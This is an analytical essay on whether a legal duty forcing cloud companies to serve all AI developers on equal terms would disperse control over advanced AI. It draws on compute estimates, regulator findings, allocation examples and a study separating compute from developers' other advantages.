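# Whether equal access to compute would disperse AI power

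## What is equal access to compute, and how is it supposed to disperse power?

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Many developers rent it from cloud companies, and the largest of those companies also build their own AI models. Some lawyers and policy groups therefore want a law that would make cloud companies serve every AI developer, including their own competitors, on the same terms and at the same prices. One of their reasons is that they expect equal access to spread the ability to build advanced AI among more developers.

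### Compute and the companies that sell it

Training and running an AI model both take enormous numbers of simple calculations, which go fastest on chips that can do many of them at once. Engineers first designed graphics processors (GPUs) to handle images, but the same parallel design suits AI. The American company Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI developers use. Analysts use its H100 chip, released in 2022, as a standard unit, measuring a fleet of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

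A cloud company fills warehouses with servers and sells the use of them over the internet. It may also sell finished software that runs on those servers, such as Google Docs, but the layer that matters most for building AI is the underlying processing, storage and networking, known as infrastructure as a service. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26 percent of that, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, while no other seller took more than 4 percent. These three are the main hyperscalers, as the largest cloud companies are called. The figures include customers such as banks and airlines as well as AI developers, so they are only a rough guide to the market in AI chips.

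In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) trace this concentration to the economics of cloud computing. Data centres cost so much that few companies can build them at scale. Switching providers is also expensive, because the customer may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system and pay an "egress fee" to move its data out. Some businesses say they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. Software makers also write for the clouds with the most users, which draws more users to those clouds.

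Some companies both buy and sell compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the AI specialist CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of companies that have enormous fleets of hardware. Yet Anthropic now ranks among the ten largest cloud sellers on Haranas's list, with 2 percent of the market. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI, is also in the top ten, with 3 percent, and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

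Developers spend compute on experiments, training and serving users (inference). In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared an earlier estimate for OpenAI with the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs, which produce the released models, took about 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data and unreleased models.

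Equal access therefore has to cover more than the chips for one big training run. A developer that could rent only that many would have a fraction of the compute that the leaders use to work out what to train, and would need more chips to serve its customers. A follower may need fewer experiments, though, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher ratio fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu leave the question open.

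### The equal-access duty

Narechania and Sitaraman, who teach at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, base their proposal on the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, which has long governed industries such as railways and telephones. Their proposal would require cloud providers to serve all comers, publish transparent and uniform prices, and treat all businesses that depend on them neutrally, including their own. Google could still own both a cloud and the Gemini models, but Google Cloud would have to treat the Gemini team as it treats Anthropic.

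The parts depend on one another. If a provider had to accept every customer but could set a different price for each, it would quote an unwelcome rival a prohibitive price. For that reason, older rules of this type made companies file their prices, known as tariffs, publicly and forbade them to charge anything else.

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns the idea into draft legislation that would forbid cloud companies to discriminate in access, price or quality among "similarly situated" customers. It would also ban particular practices, including discounts for committed spending, free cloud credits, egress fees and steering scarce chips to preferred customers. The law's effect would depend heavily on how "similarly situated" is interpreted, since a startup that wants a thousand chips for a month and a lab that wants a million for years are not obviously comparable. Ramzanali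 accepts that the law would not cover private clouds, which are data centres that a company runs only for itself, such as Meta's AI data centres.

Neither version increases the number of chips. When demand exceeds supply, an equal-access duty limits how a provider may choose among its customers.

The duty often appears alongside other remedies. Structural separation would forbid one company to own both a cloud and an AI business, much as the Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from hauling the commodities of companies in which they held a stake. A public authority would set the price under rate regulation, whereas the duty requires only that the price be equal, so it can still be high. Public compute is capacity that a government owns, buys or subsidises and allocates by public rules.

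Narechania and Sitaraman think equal-access rules alone may be a second-best answer to favouritism. A regulator can easily see whether a company owns a business that separation rules forbid, but to enforce neutrality it has to audit conduct or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to offend the provider they rely on. *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, recommends combining non-discriminatory access with separation and public investment, so the benefits advocates expect from that package are not evidence for equal-access rules alone.

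### From equal access to dispersed power

Narechania and Sitaraman predict that their rules would "enable more model developers to build and train new models". They make this prediction after proposing to apply the duty to chip makers, cloud companies and commercial stores of training data, so it is not clearly a forecast about the cloud alone. They do not quantify "more" or say there whether the newcomers would match the leaders. The deconcentration argument goes further. It holds that an equal-access duty would spread control over advanced AI among more independent actors, and it needs four premises.

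1. Cloud companies deny some capable developers compute, or charge them more for it than they charge others.
2. Compute is these developers' binding constraint, the input whose shortage stops them from advancing, so that more of any other input would help little.
3. The duty would bring some of them to the frontier, meaning that their newest models would be among the strongest available at release.
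4. More frontier developers means less concentrated power.

There is direct evidence that cloud companies treat customers unequally. In January 2025 the FTC, a US competition regulator, published a staff study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The three cloud companies, which also develop their own AI models, had invested more than $20 billion. The FTC staff thought the partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing resources and engineering talent. Ramzanali cites the study's findings that hyperscalers gave their partners preferential prices and that one of them pushed a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such deals raise the barriers for rivals. This is all good evidence that cloud companies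 discriminate, but much weaker evidence that the customers who lost out could have built frontier models, which the premise also requires.

The argument that compute is the binding constraint often rests on a loop described in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. An equal-access duty would affect only one part of this loop. It could stop a provider from refusing or overcharging a newcomer, but the newcomer would still have to find the money for compute, while the established developer would already have revenue from its customers. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves count capital and good data among the barriers to entry.

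They also suggest in their article that, because training is so expensive, the number of foundation models (large general models on which others build applications) that can exist for any one class of task may be "quite limited", and perhaps should be for the sake of efficiency. Narechania had argued earlier that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If that is right, equal access might produce many more companies that adapt existing models but hardly any more that build the strongest ones.

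Narechania and Sitaraman worry about concentrated wealth and about companies with outsized influence over information and politics. The Open Markets Institute worries that a few giants will steer innovation. Having more developers would ease these worries about power only to the extent that the newcomers could act independently, and under the equal-access duty, many of them would rent compute from the same three companies.

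The argument fails if any of its four premises fails, so it can be unlikely to hold even when each premise looks likely. If each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The premises can also be true to different degrees. For example, a duty that brought one developer to the frontier would satisfy the third premise but disperse very little power.

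There are other reasons for the duty even if this premise is wrong. Fair prices matter to hospitals and app makers that don't plan to train a frontier model. Nie and colleagues object to private companies deciding which services may exist online, and cite Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Ramzanali warns that hyperscalers could pick the winners among AI applications. Ramzanali also argues from resilience, noting that failures at Amazon and Microsoft in October 2025 cut some people off from their bank accounts and took down an airline's website. The duty would help with outages only indirectly. Every customer could still be on the same three clouds, but ending egress fees would make it cheaper to keep a second provider in reserve.

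### Three measures of dispersal

The simplest measure of dispersal is the number of frontier developers. Counting them requires a cut-off, such as including every developer whose best model is no more than six months behind the leader's.

A count of developers does not show how much compute each one has, so it helps to look at their shares of compute too. Economists often summarize shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentages. It equals 10,000 when one holder has everything and 2,500 when four hold equal amounts. The result depends on whether the shares are of all the world's AI compute or only of the compute that frontier developers use. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

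The remaining measure is the leader's lead, which is the number of months between its release of a model and the day its nearest rival matches that model. It is the most relevant measure if the concern is that a single company will pull away from everyone else.

The number of frontier developers, the concentration of compute among them and the length of the leader's lead can move in different directions. Suppose that three frontier developers hold 35, 35 and 30 percent of the compute that the whole group uses, and that the leader is one month ahead. An equal-access duty brings in three newcomers with 5 percent each, all of them five months behind. The leader, free to rent as much compute as it can pay for, expands to 55 percent and moves four months ahead of its nearest rival, while the other two established developers fall to 15 percent each. The number of frontier developers has doubled,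 but the largest share has risen from 35 to 55 percent, the index has risen slightly from 3,350 to 3,550, and the lead has grown from one month to four. If two newcomers then merged and drew level with the leader, the number of developers would fall, but the lead would disappear.

Real figures diverge in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, applies a concentration index to the output of frontier models, defined loosely enough to include 164 in 2025. The index was about 490 that year when measured by developer, roughly what twenty developers with equal output would produce. When measured by the developers' nationality, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, as capability became more concentrated in the United States and China. An equal-access duty that added a dozen American developers could lower the index by developer and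 raise the index by nationality.

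## Who lacks compute now, and who would get it under an equal-access duty?

The deconcentration argument starts from the premise that cloud companies deny compute to some capable developers or charge them more for it. In 2026 nearly every AI developer, including the richest, wanted more chips than it could get, so a shortage alone is not a sign of discrimination. To test the premise, it helps to know who uses the world's compute, how they got it, and how cloud companies treat customers left waiting.

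### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that chip makers had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if installation usually takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' language models, image generators, biology models and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

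In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five, with a range it thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
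| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

These central estimates total about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million. If only 12 million were operating, that total would be about half, although slower installation would also lower the figures for Google and Meta. The share is therefore probably, but not certainly, less than half.

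The figure for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It then calculated how many of each type that capacity could run, allowing for the power used by the rest of the server, and converted the result to H100-equivalents. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental prices of the time and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate based on power.

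The Anthropic figure is weaker because it relies on a competitor's claim. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if it pays less for capacity because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana provides some physical evidence. That campus alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents a lot more elsewhere.

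Google and Meta do not publish how much compute their AI labs use, so estimates involve guesswork. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of Cloud's half, because business customers run Gemini there, and 57 percent of the rest. That gives DeepMind 46 percent of Google's roughly 3.4 million operating H100-equivalents, but its real share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

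Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A newcomer could in principle rent some of the compute that the leading developers don't use, but it would have few large owners to rent from.

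Less compute may also be available to rent each year. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If that happened, the treatment of smaller customers would matter much more than it does now.

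### Competitors that rent to one another

OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have grown as they did if cloud companies routinely refused to serve their AI competitors. Google builds its own model, Gemini, but rents chips to both companies. Meta rents from Google too. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it signed a deal in February 2026 to supply OpenAI.

SpaceX rented out a data centre that its own AI lab had been using. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, near Memphis, and part of a second site, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. xAI said Anthropic would use the capacity to serve paying Claude subscribers.

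SpaceX had its own reasons for the deal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transfer delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. The site was therefore worth less to SpaceX than its size suggests. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since kept renting out compute while sidelining some of its own AI projects. A company that trails in AI may earn more from renting compute to competitors than from its own models.

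Access to compute rented from a competitor can be precarious. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the US securities regulator. In June the terms allowed either side to give 90 days' notice to end the deal, starting in about August. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice before January 2027. Anthropic gets a lot of compute from a competitor that could take it back within months. An equal-access duty might help here even though SpaceX has not refused Anthropic anything, because a provider that must serve every customer could not end a contract just to weaken a rival.

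OpenAI and Anthropic are attractive customers, so their success in renting compute is weak evidence about whether smaller developers can do the same. Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, did reach a similar deal. It will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). At the rate Google has agreed to pay SpaceX, $150 million a month would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. To rent from a competitor, Reflection needed enough money to commit to three and a half years of payments.

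### The shortage of 2026

Chips became much harder to rent in 2026 as more people used AI agents, which carry out long tasks and need far more compute than chatbots. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes the shortage that spring. On the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract, the price of an hour on one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Bank of America analysts expected demand to exceed supply through at least 2029.

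Large customers with long contracts also paid more. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. In August 2025, customers signing three-year contracts paid between $1.30 and $1.60. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, so the shortage may not explain the whole increase.

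In late 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent and lengthened the minimum contract for smaller customers from one year to three. A startup with 18 months of funding cannot safely commit to three years of payments. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the cloud company Nebius, recalled in sponsored content on The Information that startups in an earlier shortage signed three- and four-year deals without knowing whether they would survive that long. Chernin sells compute to startups and has an interest in telling such stories, but CoreWeave's new terms make his account believable.

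The leading developers were also short of compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for capacity and had to shelve projects. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for other work. Anthropic's service failed so often that some business customers left, and the Colossus 1 lease followed within weeks. An equal-access duty could only have changed which developers lacked compute.

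### Refusal, delay and worse terms

Developers who say they cannot get compute may mean that a provider refused to sell to them, made them wait, or offered them worse terms than it gave others. An equal-access duty would deal with each differently, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The most serious complaint, and the one with the least evidence, is that cloud companies turn away developers that compete with their own AI business or a partner's. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes no such case. FTC staff raised it only as a possibility, since a cloud company that owns part of one developer has a reason to hold back that developer's rivals. The nearest case appears in an internal document from 2023, in which one of the three cloud companies admitted that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts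 of GPU time. This stemmed from scarcity and the startups' inability to commit to long deals, and there is no sign that the company was protecting a partner.

This doesn't show that refusals are rare. The staff collected documents only from the five companies in the partnerships, none of which had much reason to record that it had shut out a competitor. A shortage also makes refusal easy to disguise. If a provider tells a startup that no chips will be available until the spring, the startup can't know whether the chips went to a customer who asked earlier or to one the provider preferred. A regulator would need to see the whole queue to find out.

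Delay is better documented. In late 2023, developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. The startup that Ramzanali describes also had to wait, because a hyperscaler pushed it down the queue to serve a large AI partner. That was favouritism, but the cause of a delay is usually harder to identify. Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, and in a shortage some customers have to wait even if the provider treats them all fairly.

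Of the barriers to getting compute, worse terms have the most evidence. FTC staff found that cloud companies gave their AI partners some discounts that were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. One cloud company complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who got steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. But the staff did not know what discounts other large customers had negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether partners got a better deal than non-partners of the same size.

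Cloud companies also give large discounts for long commitments. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some GPU services to customers who signed up for three years. A startup that cannot commit pays more than twice as much per hour as one that can, even though Google offers both the same published terms. CoreWeave could similarly satisfy an equal-access duty by requiring three-year contracts from everyone, which would not help customers who can commit to only one year. To remove this disadvantage, a law would have to restrict both commitment discounts and minimum terms. Ramzanali's draft tries to restrict the discounts.

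The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined cloud computing as a whole and concluded that competition was not working well (*Cloud Services Market Investigation*, summary of final decision, 2025). Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of the infrastructure market in the UK and the European Economic Area, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year.

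These findings support the case for regulating the cloud, but they provide little evidence about AI developers. The CMA noted that only a small number of customers, mostly model developers, rented infrastructure built on AI chips, and that AI had not yet changed cloud competition much. Its summary contains no finding that a provider refused or mistreated an AI developer. The CMA's conclusions also differ from Ramzanali's on two practices that the draft law would ban. It found that discounts for committed spending did not harm competition in their current form, because other providers could profitably compete against them, and that free credits were not currently harming it. But the CMA was assessing whether these practices shut out other cloud companies, and a discount that does not harm a rival cloud could still leave a startup paying more than OpenAI for the same chips.

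Neither investigation has led to anything like an equal-access duty. The inquiry group had recommended that the CMA consider special powers over Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud, but on 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open the necessary investigations for now, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Instead, it accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, and turned to Microsoft's business software. The FTC study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the study's significance uncertain after the change of US administration.

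The premise is therefore partly right. Cloud companies give some AI developers better terms than others, and smaller developers have had long waits. But the evidence does not show that cloud companies commonly refuse to serve capable competitors. Small developers are also at a disadvantage partly because they cannot make large, long-term commitments, and equal terms would not change that.

### Compute that the duty would miss

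A duty on cloud companies applies most naturally to the compute they sell. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million of these, and nearly all of that came from their own parent companies. If the duty covered only sales to outside customers, it would regulate how OpenAI and Anthropic get their compute, but not how three of their main competitors get theirs.

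Narechania and Sitaraman's neutrality rule would cover Google Cloud's dealings with the Gemini team, but Google could build data centres for DeepMind that aren't part of Google Cloud. To close that gap, the law would have to govern how a company divides its own machines among its teams. A regulator would have to judge whether Google was right to give a new batch of chips to DeepMind, to its advertising systems or to outside customers.

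Equal prices would do little when the seller and the buyer are parts of the same company. If Google charged DeepMind the same price it charges Anthropic, the money would stay within Google, and its real cost would still be what it spends to build and run the chips. Epoch AI thinks this may be less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. To give outsiders equal access, the rule would have to control how much compute DeepMind gets or make Google sell to others at cost.

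A broad duty could also reduce the amount of compute for rent. SpaceX chose to rent to Anthropic, Google and Reflection, and Meta may start selling some of its capacity too. If selling to one customer obliged them to serve every comparable customer on the same terms, they might keep their chips for themselves. A rule could exempt companies that rent out only a little compute, but SpaceX probably wouldn't qualify, since one customer alone pays it $3.1 billion a month.

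Existing contracts would delay the duty's effect. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis describe five-year contracts as typical for large AI customers, and a new law might not override them. The delay need not be long, though, because the stock of AI compute is growing quickly. If it triples in a year, two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year is new. The duty could apply to this new capacity unless the leaders had already reserved it.

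### Dividing a scarce supply

Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of compute to rent and four customers. The leading developer asks for 90 units, another frontier developer for 60, a second-tier lab (one that trains its own general models but trails the frontier) for 10, and a university for 5. These requests total 165 units, so the company cannot meet them all in full. An equal-access duty forbids it to favour any customer, but several ways of dividing the compute could count as equal.

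| Rule | Leader | Other frontier developer | Second-tier lab | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount requested | 90 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Highest bidders first | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All requests cut by the same proportion | 55 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 15 units reserved for small users | 51 | 34 | 10 | 5 |

The company could raise its price until customers wanted only 100 units. This would satisfy a duty of equal terms, because everyone would face the same public price, but the compute would go to the customers who could pay the most. If the leader can pay the most and the other frontier developer comes next, the leader gets all 90 units it wants, the other frontier developer gets the remaining 10, and the second-tier lab and the university get nothing.

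A regulator could instead hold the price down and make the company cut every request by the same proportion. Each customer would get about 61 percent of what it asked for (100/165). Compared with selling to the highest bidders, this takes about 35 units from the leader and gives 26 to the other frontier developer, 6 to the second-tier lab and 3 to the university. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the four shares falls from 8,200 to about 4,340, so compute is less concentrated. But most of the compute taken from the leader goes to a company that was already at the frontier, and the leader still has nine times as much as the second-tier lab, the same ratio as in their requests.

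Proportional cuts also reward customers for exaggerating their needs. If the leader asked for 180 units instead of 90 and the other requests stayed the same, it would get about 71 units, while the second-tier lab would fall to 4. The others could inflate their requests too, but a developer with a larger business can more plausibly claim to need a huge amount. The regulator could require customers to pay for whatever they request, which would discourage exaggeration but again favor those with more money.

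To change the nine-to-one ratio, the rule has to treat customers differently by size. If it reserves 15 units for small users, the second-tier lab and the university get everything they asked for. The two frontier developers share the other 85 in proportion to their requests, which leaves the leader with about five times as much as the second-tier lab. A cap of 42.5 units per customer would narrow the gap slightly more. The cap would formally apply to every customer, but only the two largest would reach it.

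There may be good reasons to give small users this preference, but a law that only forbids discrimination among similarly situated customers does not provide it. Lawmakers would have to decide openly how much compute to set aside and who qualifies, including whether a lab partly owned by a larger developer counts as small.

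## How much of a leading developer's advantage comes from compute?

The second premise of the deconcentration argument is that smaller developers are held back by a lack of compute. More compute would bring them to the frontier only if this is true. The premise would be wrong if they trail mainly because their methods are worse, and hard to defend if they barely trail.

### Separating compute from "secret sauce"

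Three MIT researchers have made the most thorough attempt to separate compute from a developer's other advantages. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and estimated the compute used to train it. The estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

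log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It accounts for going from 90 to 95 percent being harder than going from 50 to 55. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, such as better published training methods, by comparing models that used the same compute at different times. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models score than other companies' models from the same period with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues call this the company's "secret sauce", and it could come from private data, skilled engineering or the use of a stronger model as a teacher. The model effect is the part of a model's score that compute, period and developer don't explain.

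The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. If a leading developer scores 85 percent, a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 72 percent. Fairer prices would usually make a smaller difference. If a startup that pays twice its competitors' hourly price got the same price as them, it could double its compute, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 56 percent.

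Because of shared progress, a model from early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match one from late 2024. Some companies also used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as the small developers in the sample. Microsoft was near the top of this range, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about ten and nine times, but they are so imprecise that either company may have had no advantage.

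### Why compute explains a third of the variation but most of the frontier

Compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, but that is a different measure from the variation across all models.

Compute explains 32 percent of the differences among models in the whole sample. Many of these models are adapted versions of the same base models, and 770 entries on the main leaderboard come from just 211 bases. Mertens and colleagues generally gave an adapted version the same training data count as its base, so compute can explain little of the difference between two versions of one model. The model effect accounts for 47 percent of the variation and is large even within a single company. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of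 efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45 percent of the variation.

The frontier figure is about how the best models became so good. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent, with the top model from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent. They attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which predicts a rise of 2.9 in the log-odds. The actual rise was 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's models usually do.

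Compute looks so important in this comparison partly because the two models differ 5,000-fold in compute. Established developers have much more similar amounts at any one time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had a little under three times as much as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and better methods could easily outweigh a difference of that size. They are much less likely to make up the difference for a newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

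Better methods can help a second-tier lab more than the compute it lacks would. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, with company methods and shared progress contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Compute is therefore not strictly a binding constraint for labs well below the frontier, because other inputs can still help them a lot. But a lab can't simply choose to match the most efficient models, since some of their advantage may be luck or specialisation in the test's kind of question.

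### Does compute cause the advantage?

A lab with better ideas finds it easier to raise money, much of which it spends on chips. Within a lab, researchers usually save the largest training run for the method that did best in smaller trials. Both patterns would make compute look more powerful than it is. The developer effects remove any advantage that stays constant over the period, but not one that grows along with a company's compute. Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to let that company's effect change over time.

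Their results suggest that 0.79 may be too high for the largest models. The coefficient fell to 0.47 when they looked only at the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute. At 0.47, the developer in the earlier example with a tenth of the leader's compute would score 78 percent instead of 72. The 5,000-fold increase in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 would predict a rise of about 1.7 in the log-odds, two-thirds of the actual rise. Shared progress would add about 0.8 and OpenAI's better methods about 0.7, so compute would still be the largest contributor, but the other two together would nearly match it.

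The compute figures for leading closed models are also uncertain, because their developers rarely publish them. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the site inferred a model's size partly from how well it performed, the data would show a link between compute and performance that nobody had measured. Without those 16 models, the best remaining model in the last period is DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. That increase in compute still contributed 1.5 to the log-odds, about twice as much as shared progress.

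The data also end just as developers were changing how they trained their best models. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Post-training improves its behaviour, and since late 2024 it has increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models because they could not measure how much compute the models used while reasoning. With them included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

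OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though its training probably used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In a rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

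Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the budget, and scaling it up further would then be expensive too. But the episode shows that a new method can suddenly change the compute needed for a given level of performance, and a regression on older models would not have predicted this change.

### The compute spent on experiments

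Mertens and colleagues counted only the compute in each model's final training run. Denain and Wu found that these runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it went to the final runs for models it released. The regression does not count the other $4.5 billion as compute.

Some of the advantage from compute may appear as secret sauce, because a company learns how to train efficiently by running experiments, which use compute. For example, GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total development compute was probably larger, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. The regression could therefore understate how much a leading developer's advantage depends on compute.

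On the other hand, a follower that learns from the leader's experiments can put a larger share of its own compute into final runs, which narrows the gap. Suppose a leader has ten times as much R&D compute as a follower. If the leader uses 10 percent of its compute for final runs, as OpenAI did, and the follower uses 23 percent, as MiniMax did, the leader's final runs would use only about 4.3 times as much compute as the follower's.

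How much compute a developer needs therefore depends on whether it wants to lead or follow. A leader needs compute to search for new methods. Followers still have to run experiments, as MiniMax and Z.ai do, using most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

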